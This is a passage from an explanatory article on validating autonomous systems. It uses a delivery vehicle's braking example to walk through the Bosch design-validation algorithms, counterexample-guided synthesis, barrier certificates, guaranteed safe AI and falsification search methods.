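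This reasoning resembles a mathematical induction, except that people judge each step, and they can accept an argument whose conclusion is false. If the quality criterion for braking were "a hundred successful stops in a row", the hundred dry stops on the test track would meet it, and condition 2 would hold for a vehicle that is unsafe in the rain. Condition 2 guarantees condition 1 only if the conclusions of the accepted arguments are true.

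This is hard to meet in a large design. As an invented example, if a design rests on 200 arguments and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about 13%. Not every wrong argument leads to harm, because the vehicle has safety margins and a second barrier, but condition 2 alone doesn't show which ones do.

### From a product idea to a first representation

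Developers begin Algorithm 1 with the product idea, in this case delivering parcels without a driver. They turn it into a high-level goal and set general quality criteria. Then they draft the parts of the representation in a fixed order:

1. They analyse the purpose, the surroundings and the basic functions, and set up a first model.
2. They look for the assumptions behind it.
3. They list the unacceptable losses and derive the constraints.
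4. They derive monitors for the assumptions and for the constraints.
5. They decide what the vehicle should do when a monitor signals.
6. They refine the quality criteria and compile the arguments.

From the third step on, the developers add any new assumption to both the set A and a separate list, exA. They need the list because the parts depend on one another. An assumption they discover while designing a monitor may contradict the model they drafted earlier.

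The team could discover an assumption about road friction in this way. An engineer programming the constraint monitor needs a value for braking deceleration and takes 4 m/s² from the model. When a colleague asks which roads this applies to, the team records a new assumption, "the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² on every street". Their quality criterion requires measurements from all weather, so they test the brakes in the rain and measure 2.5 m/s². They then change the assumption to "at least 2.5 m/s²", which the tests support.

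Algorithm 1 fails if the developers cannot make the arguments meet the quality criteria. Otherwise, they take the draft and the list of new assumptions to Algorithm 2.

### One new assumption and its consequences

In Algorithm 2, the developers check every part of the representation against each new assumption on the list. When an element of the model no longer fits, they change it using Algorithm 3b. They then adjust the other parts and put any further assumptions on a new list for the next round. They stop when a round produces no new assumptions. Poddey and colleagues then call the representation self-consistent.

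In Algorithm 3b, the developers change one element, hold the others fixed, and make sure the result fits the assumption that prompted the change. Then they look for the assumptions behind the new version and derive strategies, monitors and arguments for it. If they find new assumptions, they return to Algorithm 2, so the two algorithms can call each other several times before the representation stops changing.

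For the delivery vehicle, the first round begins with "the brakes deliver at least 2.5 m/s² on every street". The developers replace the 4 m/s² in the model, and the stopping distance from 10 m/s rises to 25 m, which exceeds the sensor's range and violates the constraint. They choose speed as the element to change and leave the sensor, the reaction time and the streets as they are. The new speed v has to satisfy

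0.5v + v²/5 ≤ 20,

which allows at most about 8.8 m/s. They choose 8 m/s, from which the vehicle stops within 16.8 m.

The constraint can stay unchanged because it contains no figures. The constraint monitor now uses 2.5 m/s², and the developers add a braking monitor set to the same value. While rewriting the arguments to include the rain tests, they notice that none of these tests took place on ice, where the brakes deliver only 1 m/s². They add "the vehicle never drives on ice" to the new list.

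The second round changes the vehicle's purpose, which in the model is still to deliver parcels on every working day, including frosty ones. The developers restrict deliveries to days above 3 °C, fit a thermometer as a monitor, and have the vehicle park when it gets colder. If the customer objects to losing winter deliveries, the developers would have to find another repair, such as a much lower speed. Relying on the thermometer also assumes that no street is icy when the air is warmer than 3 °C.

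In the third round, the developers compare this with road temperatures measured in past winters, which we suppose support it. Nothing else in the representation has to change, and nobody thinks of a further assumption, so the representation is now self-consistent.

However, it still contains the sensor's range of 20 m, which the developers copied from the data sheet and never listed as an assumption. If fog cuts the range to 15 m on a wet street, the vehicle needs 16.8 m to stop and hits the obstacle at 3 m/s. The list of new assumptions can therefore be empty even though the developers have missed some.

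### Refining the design and stepping back

Once a representation is self-consistent and its arguments meet the criteria, the developers can use Algorithm 3a to make the design more concrete. They select one or more elements of the model and pass them to Algorithm 3b without any extra condition. For example, they might replace "brakes at 2.5 m/s² or more on wet streets" with a particular brake and tyre. The new version depends on tread depth, so they add an assumption about it, a weekly inspection to monitor it, and evidence of how grip falls as tyres wear. The result is the representation at level 1. They repeat this process until the design is concrete enough to build.

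Sometimes the developers can't continue because they can't make the arguments meet the quality criteria or because no version of an element fits the rest. Poddey and colleagues call this "exit with failure". The developers then look for a different change at the same level. If there isn't one, they move up one level at a time until they find a change that works. They try nearby levels first because each step up discards evidence, and they can usually reuse only part of it.

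Suppose the developers had discovered the wet roads only after fixing the speed at 10 m/s at level 0, the sensor at level 1 and the brake at level 2. A stronger brake would not help, because the grip between tyre and road limits the deceleration. They would have to go back to level 1 and look for a sensor with a range of more than 25 m. The brake tests would remain useful, but the developers would have to repeat the sensor tests. If no such sensor existed at an acceptable price, they would have to return to level 0 and reduce the speed or exclude wet roads.

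Further refinement cannot bring the wet streets back. Let S_i be the set of situations and designs that the representation at level i covers. When developers refine it, they choose from what is in S_i, so

S_0 ⊇ S_1 ⊇ S_2 ⊇ …

If wet streets are missing from S_1, they are missing from every later set and from every test the developers base on those sets. Wrongly including something in S_1, such as driving on the pavement, is easier to repair because the developers can still exclude it at level 2. This is a good reason to keep early descriptions broad, and it explains why Poddey and colleagues want the arguments for each level to be complete before anyone refines that level.

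### What each step depends on

Each step of the procedure works only if its own assumption holds. The last column gives examples of how each assumption could fail for the delivery vehicle.

| Step | Assumption behind it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Listing unacceptable losses | The list contains every serious loss | Nobody lists the cyclist who swerves into traffic to avoid the parked vehicle |
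| Looking for assumptions | Somebody thinks of each important one | Nobody asks in which weather the sensor reaches 20 m |
| Deriving monitors | The signal comes before the harm | The first hard stop on a wet street is already an emergency |
| Deriving strategies | The vehicle can still carry them out | The street is too slippery for it to pull over |
| Rechecking every part (2) | People recognise which entries a new assumption affects | The 4 m/s² survives in the constraint monitor |
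| Changing one element (3b) | The developers can reach a valid design one change at a time | A repair requires a new speed and a new sensor together |
| Refining the design (3a) | The level above is valid | The brake's designer relies on a grip figure that is wrong for this town |
| Accepting the arguments | The criteria exclude arguments with false conclusions | A hundred dry stops count as sufficient evidence |

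Developers who follow Algorithm 3b literally change one element at a time, so they can miss a valid design that requires two changes. Suppose the customer insists on at least 9 m/s, and the best affordable sensor has a range of 22 m. At 9 m/s the vehicle needs 20.7 m to stop on a wet road, so lowering the speed is not enough with the old 20 m sensor. At 10 m/s it needs 25 m, so the new sensor is not enough either. Making both changes would work, but the developers would try each one separately, fail twice and step up a level. They can avoid this by treating speed and sensor as a single element, if they notice that the two need to change together.

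### Does the procedure end, and has anyone tested it?

Poddey and colleagues do not prove that the procedure ends. Algorithm 2 continues as long as each round reveals a new assumption, and repairs tend to introduce more. For example, the ban on ice required a thermometer, which could require a check for faulty readings, and that check would have assumptions of its own. A real team would stop when the remaining assumptions seemed harmless, but the algorithm has no such rule. It also does not specify how long the developers should keep improving an argument before they count the attempt as a failure.

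Algorithm 3b also contains an error as printed. Developers record new assumptions in the list exA, but at the end they check whether a different list, exA_i, is empty. The algorithm empties exA_i at the start and never adds to it, so anyone following the steps exactly would always finish there and never pass the new assumptions to Algorithm 2. Nobody would then recheck the design after adding an assumption such as "the vehicle never drives on ice". The surrounding text makes the intention clear, so engineers are unlikely to be misled, but running the algorithms exactly as printed would probably have revealed the error.

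The paper reports no experiment. It does not compare a team that used the procedure with one that did not, or work through an example with a real vehicle, so it is unclear how many false assumptions the procedure would catch or how much work this would take.

Finding the assumptions is the most important step and the least precise. Developers are told to "apply conscientious process", which Poddey and colleagues do not define further, so two equally conscientious teams could come up with different lists. *Setting AI in context* (2022), an interview study about automated driving, identifies missing documentation of assumptions about the operating context as a major problem. The engineers who developed individual functions had too little part in defining the context, and they often misinterpreted or questioned the definition. Even a complete list would not help the delivery vehicle if the person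 who programs its brakes misreads it.

The developers also cannot easily tell when the list is long enough. According to a 2020 article from the University of York, one of the biggest open questions in the field is how anyone can know that they understand the surroundings well enough to derive a complete set of safety requirements. Algorithm 2 is useful because it ensures that developers follow up the assumptions they find, but they must still find those assumptions themselves and judge when they have found enough.

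### Why write it as an algorithm?

Poddey and colleagues consider the formal version necessary because validation involves so many details that people designing a development process could easily overlook some. They add that readers mainly interested in the general idea may skip the algorithms, as long as they understand that developers can enforce condition 1 only indirectly.

The friction example gives this modest claim some support. Most engineers would lower the speed after measuring weak brakes in the rain, but they might well forget to change the figure in the constraint monitor, rewrite the argument or ask about ice. Using the algorithm as a checklist makes them consider each of these. A checklist can be useful without a proof of termination, but it can't justify the confidence that people usually place in a formal proof.

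Poddey and colleagues outline a development process for everyday use, sys²val (short for "systematic, system view based approach to validation"). They describe it as strongly influenced by Leveson and by Jens Rasmussen, who studied how people operate complex systems. They want to extend this work so that developers can trace decisions more easily, make a stronger case that their analysis is complete, and apply it to open contexts.

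The models in sys²val are "open", which means that developers expect to refine them later and do not try to describe the whole operational design domain at the start. After analyzing losses and constraints, developers carry out a hazard and risk analysis to see which dangers should shape the design. This resembles the start of Algorithm 1, but sys²val also includes a step in the other direction, called "contribution analysis". Developers examine an existing component, such as a radar sensor, identify the assumptions it depends on, and add them to the more abstract model. For a radar, these might concern how strongly objects reflect its signal and where there are metal structures along the route.

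A contribution analysis could have prevented the delivery vehicle's problem in fog, because the developers would have asked, before choosing the sensor, in which conditions the 20 m on its data sheet applies. Poddey and colleagues argue that a design process that only works downwards from the goal can produce a system that is impossible to build or very hard to validate.

The evidence in sys²val comes from understanding the system, from simulation and from observing the real world. Observation continues after release and feeds back into the developers' understanding. Poddey and colleagues argue that none of these sources is a "silver bullet". Developers can simulate a sensor failure, for example, but they still need real driving to find what the model omits. The 2019 paper only sketches sys²val and leaves a detailed account for later.

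It also lists problems that the authors could not solve. The first is the amount of information. If a representation has 500 statements and a round brings up 20 new assumptions, the developers must make 10,000 comparisons before the next round (the numbers are again invented). Poddey and colleagues write that managing so many connected fragments of knowledge is well beyond the state of the art in knowledge engineering. Two other problems are that there is no theory for combining evidence and that society's expectations change. Both make it harder to set the quality criteria that condition 2 depends on.

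### Later work

Later projects have returned to these problems. The German project VVM (2023) developed an assurance framework for automated vehicles, with formal formats and software tools for verification and validation tasks, but its concepts for the safety argument "are not fully formalized". Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025), at TU Braunschweig, still see a need for processes that guide developers in creating and maintaining a safety argument, and they derive requirements for one. They expect that automated vehicles in open contexts will inevitably be involved in incidents, so the argument has to hold up when events occur that its writers did not foresee.

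UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires indicators that keep checking whether a safety case is still valid. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) finds that there are many examples of such indicators, but developers often don't state how they contribute to safety. The Bosch procedure would require an explicit argument for each indicator.

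*Agiler Lebenszyklusprozess für die modellbasierte Gewährleistung der Betriebssicherheit hochautomatisierter Fahrfunktionen* (Erz, 2026) describes a process that also alternates between design and checking. Erz, who worked at Bosch during the early years of this doctoral research, applies it to a highway pilot, a system that drives by itself on motorways. The case study goes through a cycle of design and validation for the operating concept, then a cycle of design and verification for the vehicle's functions, and finally joins the two in simulation. This example is far more detailed than any in the 2019 paper, but it demonstrates Erz's own process rather than the four algorithms. The dissertation leaves how to systematically derive numerical criteria for acceptable risk to future research, so the difficulty with the quality criteria remained in 2026.

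Salem, Haber and colleagues (2022) draw directly on the Bosch work in *Ein Beitrag zur durchgängigen, formalen Verhaltensspezifikation automatisierter Straßenfahrzeuge*. They take the term "deductive gaps" from Stellet and colleagues and argue that developers must document their assumptions to find and close such gaps. Their own method for this is semantic norm behaviour analysis. Developers choose sources such as the German traffic code, describe the relevant objects and relations in an ontology (a formal vocabulary that a computer can process), and write rules for inferring what the vehicle may do. If the inferred behaviour is unsafe or illegal, the developers go back to the rules, the ontology or the choice of sources, depending on where the error lies.

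One of their examples is a pedestrian crossing. The traffic code refers to pedestrians who recognisably want to cross, but doesn't define how to recognise them. The developers have to decide, perhaps with the help of court rulings, and record their decision as an assumption. The follow-up paper, *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024), criticises methods that translate traffic rules straight into logic, because the formulas then hide such decisions. In two example scenarios, the researchers found that explicit assumptions helped them identify and deal with faults in a specification. This supports the central idea of the Bosch procedure, but the evidence is small-scale and comes from the method's own inventors.

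Their method also uses a program called a logic reasoner to check whether the ontology and the rules are consistent, which people would have to do by hand in Algorithm 2. The reasoner can detect a contradiction between two statements only if somebody has entered both.

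## When can a machine run the loop and prove the result?

A computer can run the design-validation loop by itself once people have written down the designs it may choose from, the specification and the conditions that a design must withstand. Developers who follow the Bosch procedure do every step themselves because their descriptions of these are still incomplete. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) automates a narrower task. A learner proposes a design, and an oracle either verifies it or returns a counterexample, which the learner uses in its next proposal. If the oracle can prove designs correct, not just search for failures, the loop can end with a proof.

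### Choosing a speed cap

Suppose the developers let a program, the learner, choose the delivery vehicle's speed cap from 10, 9 and 8 m/s. The sensor's range is still 20 m and the reaction time is still 0.5 s. The specification requires the vehicle to stop within 20 m at every braking strength between 2.5 and 6 m/s². The customer wants quick deliveries, so the learner starts with the highest cap.

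1. The learner proposes 10 m/s. The oracle finds that the vehicle needs 25 m when the brakes deliver 2.5 m/s², and returns 2.5 as a counterexample.
2. The learner stores the counterexample and tries the other caps on it. At 9 m/s the vehicle needs 4.5 + 16.2 = 20.7 m, so the learner drops this cap without consulting the oracle.
3. The learner proposes 8 m/s. Stronger braking always shortens the stop, so 2.5 m/s² is the worst case in the range, and there the vehicle stops after 16.8 m. The oracle confirms that the cap is correct.

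This proves that the cap is safe for every braking strength in the range. On ice the vehicle would still need 36 m to stop, but the developers left ice out of the range, so the oracle would never return it as a counterexample.

The program also cannot choose a design outside its list. If the customer rejected 8 m/s as too slow, the program could only report that no speed cap works. If the developers let it choose the speed cap and the sensor together, it could find paired changes that engineers using Algorithm 3b can miss.

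### Queries and answers

Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, define a family of such methods, which they call oracle-guided inductive synthesis. A problem consists of four parts, ⟨C, E, Φ, O⟩:

- E is the domain of examples. An example is one input with its output, such as "braking 2.5, hits the obstacle".
- C is the candidate class. Each candidate is a set of examples, namely everything that the design would do. The 10 m/s cap contains "braking 2.5, hits" and "braking 4, stops".
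- Φ is the specification, which is the set of correct candidates. Here it contains only the 8 m/s cap.
- O is the oracle interface. It determines which types of query the learner can make and which types of response it can get.

The learner has to find a candidate in C that belongs to Φ, and it can access E and Φ only through O. A specification in formal methods is usually a set of permitted behaviours, but Jha and Seshia define Φ as a set of candidates because some requirements, such as certain security policies, depend on all of a program's behaviours taken together.

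Whether the loop proves its result depends on the type of query it sends to the oracle. For a counterexample query, the oracle returns a counterexample if it can find one, so an empty response may mean only that the search missed one. A correctness query requires the oracle to confirm or refute the candidate, so a positive response amounts to a proof. Jha and Seshia model standard CEGIS with the weaker counterexample query, so a CEGIS loop can end without a proof.

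Sometimes checking a candidate against the specification takes too much computation, or nobody has a complete specification. The learner can then use a distinguishing-input query to look for another candidate that fits all the examples so far, and an input on which the two candidates differ. The oracle gives the correct output for that input, which rules out at least one of them. Researchers have used this method to work out what deliberately obscured malware does.

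All of this assumes the oracle's responses are correct. If an error in the oracle made it accept 9 m/s, the learner could not detect the mistake.

### Does the loop end, and how soon?

The loop always ends if the candidate class is finite and every counterexample rules out at least one more candidate, but it may never end if the class is infinite. Suppose the cap can be any number, and the learner always proposes the highest cap that survives the stored counterexamples. The learner first proposes 10 m/s. The oracle then returns braking strengths of 3, 2.75 and 2.625 m/s² in successive rounds, halving the gap to 2.5 each time. The learner responds with caps of about 9.6, 9.2 and 9.0 m/s. It keeps approaching the highest safe cap of about 8.8 m/s without reaching it, so the loop never ends even though every response is correct. A learner that rounded each cap down to a whole number would soon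 arrive at 8 m/s.

Jha and Seshia (2014) prove in *Are There Good Mistakes?* that if some learner can solve a class of problems with minimal counterexamples, some learner can also solve it with arbitrary ones. They illustrate why minimal counterexamples might seem to help with a program that must learn the rectangle with corners (−1, −1) and (1, 1) on a grid of whole numbers. An oracle that always returns the wrong point nearest the centre could produce (0, 2), (0, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which fix all four sides. The theorem concerns whether a learner eventually settles on the right program, not how quickly.

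Restricting the counterexamples can hide errors. Engineers often simulate a system only for as long as its longest known successful run. Jha and Seshia model this with an oracle that returns only counterexamples smaller than some correct example it has already provided. If the target is "all numbers up to 100", every wrong number is larger than every correct one, so this oracle never returns a counterexample. Similarly, if a delivery vehicle's brakes overheat after 40 minutes and its longest known successful trip lasted 30, the simulations would never reveal the fault.

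With unlimited memory, a learner that uses this restricted oracle can solve strictly fewer classes of problems than an ordinary CEGIS learner. With limited memory, it fails on some classes that the ordinary learner can solve, but solves some that the ordinary learner cannot. The restricted oracle's responses depend on earlier examples, so a learner can use carefully chosen queries to recover examples it had no room to store, which an ordinary oracle's responses don't allow.

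The choice of counterexample also affects the number of rounds. If the oracle had rejected the 10 m/s cap with a braking strength of 3.2 m/s², the vehicle would have needed 20.6 m to stop from 10 m/s but only 17.2 m from 9 m/s. The learner would then have proposed 9 m/s and needed a second counterexample to rule it out. Finding the fewest counterexamples that together eliminate every wrong candidate is a version of the set-cover problem. Jha and Seshia prove that solving a finite synthesis problem with the minimum number of queries is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case, but the loop can still finish without using the minimum.

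They also give a lower bound, the teaching dimension. A teaching sequence for a candidate c is a list of labelled examples that fits c and no other candidate in the class. If T(c) is the set of all such sequences and |τ| is the length of a sequence τ, the teaching dimension is

TD(C) = max over c in C of (min over τ in T(c) of |τ|).

The teaching dimension is the number of examples that a perfect teacher needs to identify the hardest candidate. One example identifies the 8 m/s cap, because only the vehicle with that cap stops at a braking strength of 2.5. One also identifies the 10 m/s cap, because only the vehicle with that cap hits the obstacle at 3. Identifying the 9 m/s cap takes two examples, one showing that the vehicle hits the obstacle at 2.5 and one showing that it stops at 3, so the teaching dimension is 2. If exactly one candidate is correct, no loop of this kind can guarantee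 success with fewer examples than the teaching dimension.

The teaching dimension can be as large as the number of candidates minus one, as it is for the three caps. A class of a million designs could therefore require 999,999 examples. Developers who want a fast loop have to choose a class whose structure keeps the number of examples small, which again depends on their knowledge of the problem.

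### Repairing the model instead of the design

A counterexample can come from an oversimplified model even when the design is fine. Programs that check large systems often use an abstraction, a simpler model that allows everything the detailed model allows, and usually more. If the abstraction allows no collision, neither does the detailed model, but a collision in the abstraction may be an artefact of the simplification.

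In counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, the program replays each counterexample in the detailed model. If the failure also occurs there, the developers have to change the design. Otherwise, the program adds enough detail to the abstraction to exclude the false counterexample and checks again.

Suppose the delivery vehicle has a rain sensor. It drives at 10 m/s on dry roads, where the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s², and at 8 m/s on wet ones. To save effort, the abstraction leaves out the weather, so it allows a speed of 10 m/s together with the wet-road braking of 2.5 m/s², which leads to a collision. This combination never occurs in the detailed model. When the program adds the weather to the abstraction, the longest stopping distances are 17.5 m on dry roads and 16.8 m on wet ones, and the proof succeeds. A CEGIS loop that used the coarse abstraction would have reduced the speed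 in all weather unnecessarily.

Refining the abstraction can only bring it closer to the detailed model, so it still lacks anything the detailed model leaves out, such as ice.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a variant in which engineers calculate how far the abstraction can differ from the detailed model and tighten the specification by that amount. If the vehicle must stop within 20 m and the abstraction's stopping distance can be wrong by up to 4 m, the vehicle has to stop within 16 m in the abstraction. At 8 m/s on a wet road it needs 16.8 m, so the check fails although the vehicle is safe. If refinement reduces the possible error to 2 m, the limit rises to 18 m and the check passes.

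### Designs with parts still missing

CEGIS picks complete designs from a list, but engineers usually design large controllers in pieces, often at different companies. *A verification-driven framework for iterative design of controllers* (Menghi, Spoletini and colleagues, 2019) presents FIDDle, a set of tools for checking a controller while parts of it are still missing. Designers draw the controller as a state machine, a diagram of states and the events that lead from one to another. They can leave some states as black boxes. Each black box has a contract, which lists the events that can occur inside it, what must be true on entry (the precondition) and what must be true on exit (the postcondition).

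The tools check whether any way of filling in the black boxes could satisfy the overall requirements, whether each contract can be met, and whether the partial design satisfies the requirements if every contract holds. Once somebody delivers a component for a black box, another check determines whether it fulfils its contract. If it does, the designers can insert it without rechecking the whole controller.

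The running example is a service that sells and delivers furniture. In the initial design, the controller reached a cancellation only after the customer had accepted the offer. This violated a requirement no matter what filled the black boxes, so the designers had to change the overall structure. In the revised design, a proposed component queried the furniture supplier but did not wait for the answer. It failed its contract, and the fault was found before integration.

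Like the arguments that Poddey and colleagues require at each level, the contracts preserve what earlier levels established, but only while the overall requirements and the model of the surroundings stay the same. If the delivery vehicle's developers discovered that they had to account for wet roads after a supplier had delivered the brake controller, it would no longer be enough for the controller to satisfy the old contract.

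Menghi and colleagues evaluated FIDDle on the control software of NASA's K9 Mars Rover. On randomly generated examples, it scaled as well as conventional model checking. The researchers consider it impossible and undesirable to fully automate the process for complex components, because the overall structure requires human insight and experience.

### Certificates for learned controllers

Engineers increasingly train neural networks to control machines, and such a network has no simple formula like the one for stopping distance. Abstractions also become too large as a system gains variables. If a program divides each variable into 100 intervals, two variables have 10,000 combinations and six have a trillion. A certificate avoids this. It is a function of the system's state, and if it satisfies certain inequalities, the system has the desired property.

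A barrier certificate proves safety. It is at least zero in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state, and it can never drop from one to the other while the system runs. For the delivery vehicle, let d be the remaining distance to the obstacle and v the speed while the vehicle brakes. A suitable function is

B(d, v) = d − v²/5.

A vehicle at 8 m/s has 16 m left when it starts to brake, so B = 16 − 12.8 = 3.2. In a collision, the distance d is zero while the vehicle is still moving, so B is negative. With a braking strength of a, B changes at the rate v(a/2.5 − 1), which is never negative if a is at least 2.5 m/s². B therefore cannot fall below zero, and the vehicle cannot hit the obstacle. This inequality covers every possible stop, so there is no need to calculate each one. On ice, where a is 1 m/s², the rate is −0.6v and the proof fails. A related tool, the Lyapunov function,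 proves that a system settles into a stable state. Like stored energy, it decreases until the system comes to rest.

For complicated systems, researchers train a neural network to serve as the certificate, often with CEGIS. The learner trains the network on sample states, and the oracle looks for a state that violates an inequality. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to the training data. The program can train the controller at the same time.

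The check is usually the slowest part of the loop. Many oracles are SMT solvers, programs that either find values satisfying a formula or prove that none exist, and they perform poorly on large networks. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the exact formula with linear upper and lower bounds. If the bounds are too loose to give an answer for some region of states, the program splits the region and tries again, much as in abstraction refinement. The team compared the method with the SMT solver dReal and, on a desktop computer with an older graphics card, used it to verify certificates for six benchmark systems.

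| Neurons per layer | Regions examined | Time with linear bounds | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | Timeout |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | Timeout |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | Not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | Not applicable |

The new method was more than 300 times faster than dReal on the two systems that dReal could finish. But the last system took 36 minutes with a network no larger than the first, because the program had to examine three million regions. These networks are also tiny by modern AI standards.

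A language model can also serve as the learner, without being trained for the purpose. In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a certificate and, where needed, a controller, both written as formulas. The program first tests the proposal on sample states, then passes each inequality to SMT solvers or to Lean, a proof assistant in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. It returns counterexamples and failed proofs to the language model for its next attempt. The language model's mistakes do not endanger the result, because the program accepts a certificate only if a solver or Lean has proved every inequality.

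The team tested this on 105 systems, 25 of which have five or more state variables. It verified 81, 63 of them without feedback. The full run took 2.5 hours. In a separate comparison, SMT solvers alone verified only 59 of the 81 successful certificates, and they were much weaker on formulas with functions such as cosine. Lean could prove many of these formulas, but it took about ten minutes per system on average, while the solvers took seconds when they succeeded.

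Cao and colleagues also found that some earlier tools proved slightly less than people might assume, because they may exclude a small area around the system's resting point or accept a numerical tolerance. Five earlier methods together verified 19 of the 51 systems that at least one of them supported, but only 11 of those certificates passed a check that allowed neither. LLM2Cert verified 40 of the 51. The same researchers designed both LLM2Cert and the benchmark, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

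Developers can also make a controller easier to check through certified training, which uses the checker's own bounds so that the network learns to satisfy them with a margin. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one such checker, reports that certified training produced a model for a four-rotor drone that was five times faster to verify than one trained with CEGIS.

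A quadrotor benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the report on an annual contest, shows the limits of such proofs. Its designers trained a small neural network to approximate a quadrotor's motion in two dimensions, and contestants had to prove that the controller keeps this modeled motion stable. To apply the result to a real drone, someone would also have to bound the approximation error and account for wind, worn rotors and the third dimension.

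### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) want to extend this kind of guarantee to AI systems in general. Their approach combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. They argue that society already demands high safety standards for critical infrastructure, and that AI systems may soon be at least as critical. They would therefore require developers to demonstrate that systems above certain levels of risk or capability are safe. They also believe that systems with such guarantees could remain competitive.

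The world model is the hardest of the three to supply. For the delivery vehicle, it consists of a formula and a range of braking strengths, and the developers still left out ice. For an AI agent that writes messages, runs code and gives advice, it would have to cover how people and other programs respond. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues see a similar difficulty with today's autonomous systems, where they think the biggest barrier to certification is ensuring that assumptions from earlier stages of engineering agree with the formal model.

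A defender of the proposal could answer that a world model does not have to predict everything. The delivery vehicle's model predicts only a lower limit on grip for all roads, not the grip of each one. A cautious limit works well when the system is still useful within it. To cover ice as well, the vehicle would have to stay below about 5.8 m/s in all weather, which is slow but feasible. But a limit that covered every possible human response to an AI agent might rule out almost everything useful the agent could do.

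Developers could instead train a world model on data, but then they would have to show that it is accurate in the situations that matter for safety. A learned model could correctly predict 99.9% of the delivery vehicle's emergency stops but be wrong about the 0.1% that happen on ice. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that good predictions alone do not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can still lead to unsafe decisions.

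The idea has since entered the broader research agenda. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes "guaranteed safety by design", citing Dalrymple and colleagues, but describes world models with formal guarantees as still challenging to construct. A more modest option is to extract part of what an AI system has learned and turn it into verified code. This suits skills that a physicist could write down as a program, such as steering a rocket, better than skills that nobody can write down, such as recognising one's mother in a photograph.

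*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes a related approach in which people declare the rules of a small world in symbols, an AI model writes a program that simulates it, and a check confirms that the program reproduces the rules exactly. An agent that plans with this program makes no errors about how the declared world changes. Any remaining errors lie in the specification or in perception, the step from sensor data to symbols. The delivery vehicle could use such a program to calculate every stopping distance exactly as the rules specify and still hit an obstacle because its camera had classified a wet road as dry.

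## How does the loop work when failures can be found but safety cannot be proved?

Many autonomous systems are too complex for the proofs that can end a CEGIS loop. A driving program may contain neural networks with millions of parameters, and its simulator may be a large piece of software that nobody can reduce to equations. Developers can still treat the system as a black box, run it in the simulator under varying conditions, and use falsification to look for a run that violates the specification. When they find one, they change the design, often by retraining a neural network, and search again.

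*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, notes that falsification and verification differ logically only by a negation, because a system is either correct on every run or wrong on at least one. In practice, falsification is much easier. A proof has to account for every run, whereas a falsifier can stop at the first failure, skip most possibilities and assume less about how the system works.

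### Scoring a near miss

If a search program learns only whether each run passed or failed, it cannot tell which of two safe runs came closer to an accident. Robustness, the score introduced earlier, provides this information. It is positive when a run satisfies the specification and negative when the run violates it. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, use a standard definition that builds the score from the parts of a temporal-logic formula:

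| Part of the formula | Score |
|---|---|
| g > 0 at one moment | The value of g |
| not φ | Minus the score of φ |
| φ₁ and φ₂ | The lower of the two scores |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | The higher of the two scores |
| always φ | The lowest score of φ at any moment |
| eventually φ | The highest score of φ at any moment before the deadline |

Suppose the delivery vehicle must always keep a gap greater than 0 m from any obstacle and must come within 2 m of the customer's door in the first 60 seconds. In one run, its smallest gap is 2.5 m, and it gets within 1.2 m of the door in time. The first requirement scores 2.5 and the second scores 2 − 1.2 = 0.8. The run takes the lower score, 0.8.

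This score depends on the units. If the developers had measured the distance to the door in centimetres, the second part would have scored 80, and the run 2.5. The search would then try to reduce the gap and ignore the door. Müller and colleagues avoid this by converting every quantity into a time, for example by dividing distances by the maximum speed.

Rules of the form "if A, then B" cause another problem, because a run in which A never happens satisfies them. A vehicle that meets no obstacles obeys "if there is an obstacle, brake" without braking. Müller and colleagues therefore score the two halves separately. Their program first steers the run towards a situation in which the rule applies, then tries to make the system respond wrongly.

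### Searching for lower scores

Suppose the simulator can vary the braking strength a and the sensor's range r, while the vehicle drives at 10 m/s. The score is again the distance left over, r − (5 + 50/a). The search program isn't given this formula and receives only the score of each run.

Simulated annealing is one of several optimisation methods for this task. The program makes a small random change to the last run it accepted. If the score falls, it accepts the new run. If the score rises by Δ, it accepts the new run with probability exp(−βΔ), so a larger β makes it less likely to accept a worse run. Accepting some worse runs helps the program escape from places where every small change raises the score although a failure lies further away. For example, starting from a = 4 m/s² and r = 20 m, with a score of 2.5, it might try 3.6 m/s² and 19.5 m. That run scores 0.6, so the program accepts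 it. The next run, at 3.8 m/s² and 19.6 m, scores 1.4. With β = 2, the program accepts this worse run with a probability of about 20%. A later run at 3.2 m/s² and 19.4 m scores −1.2 and is a counterexample.

The cross-entropy method adjusts a whole probability distribution instead of a single run, and it can make progress before it finds any failure. Suppose the range stays at 20 m and the program draws ten braking strengths from a bell curve with a mean of 4 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.4. None of the ten runs fails, but the two with the lowest scores had braking strengths of 3.4 and 3.6, so the program moves the mean to 3.5 and draws again. (For simplicity, the standard deviation stays the same and both runs count equally.) The vehicle hits the obstacle at any braking strength below about 3.3, so moving the mean raises the chance that a draw leads to a collision from about 5% to about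 34%. According to Corso and colleagues, users often keep between 1% and 20% of the runs in each round.

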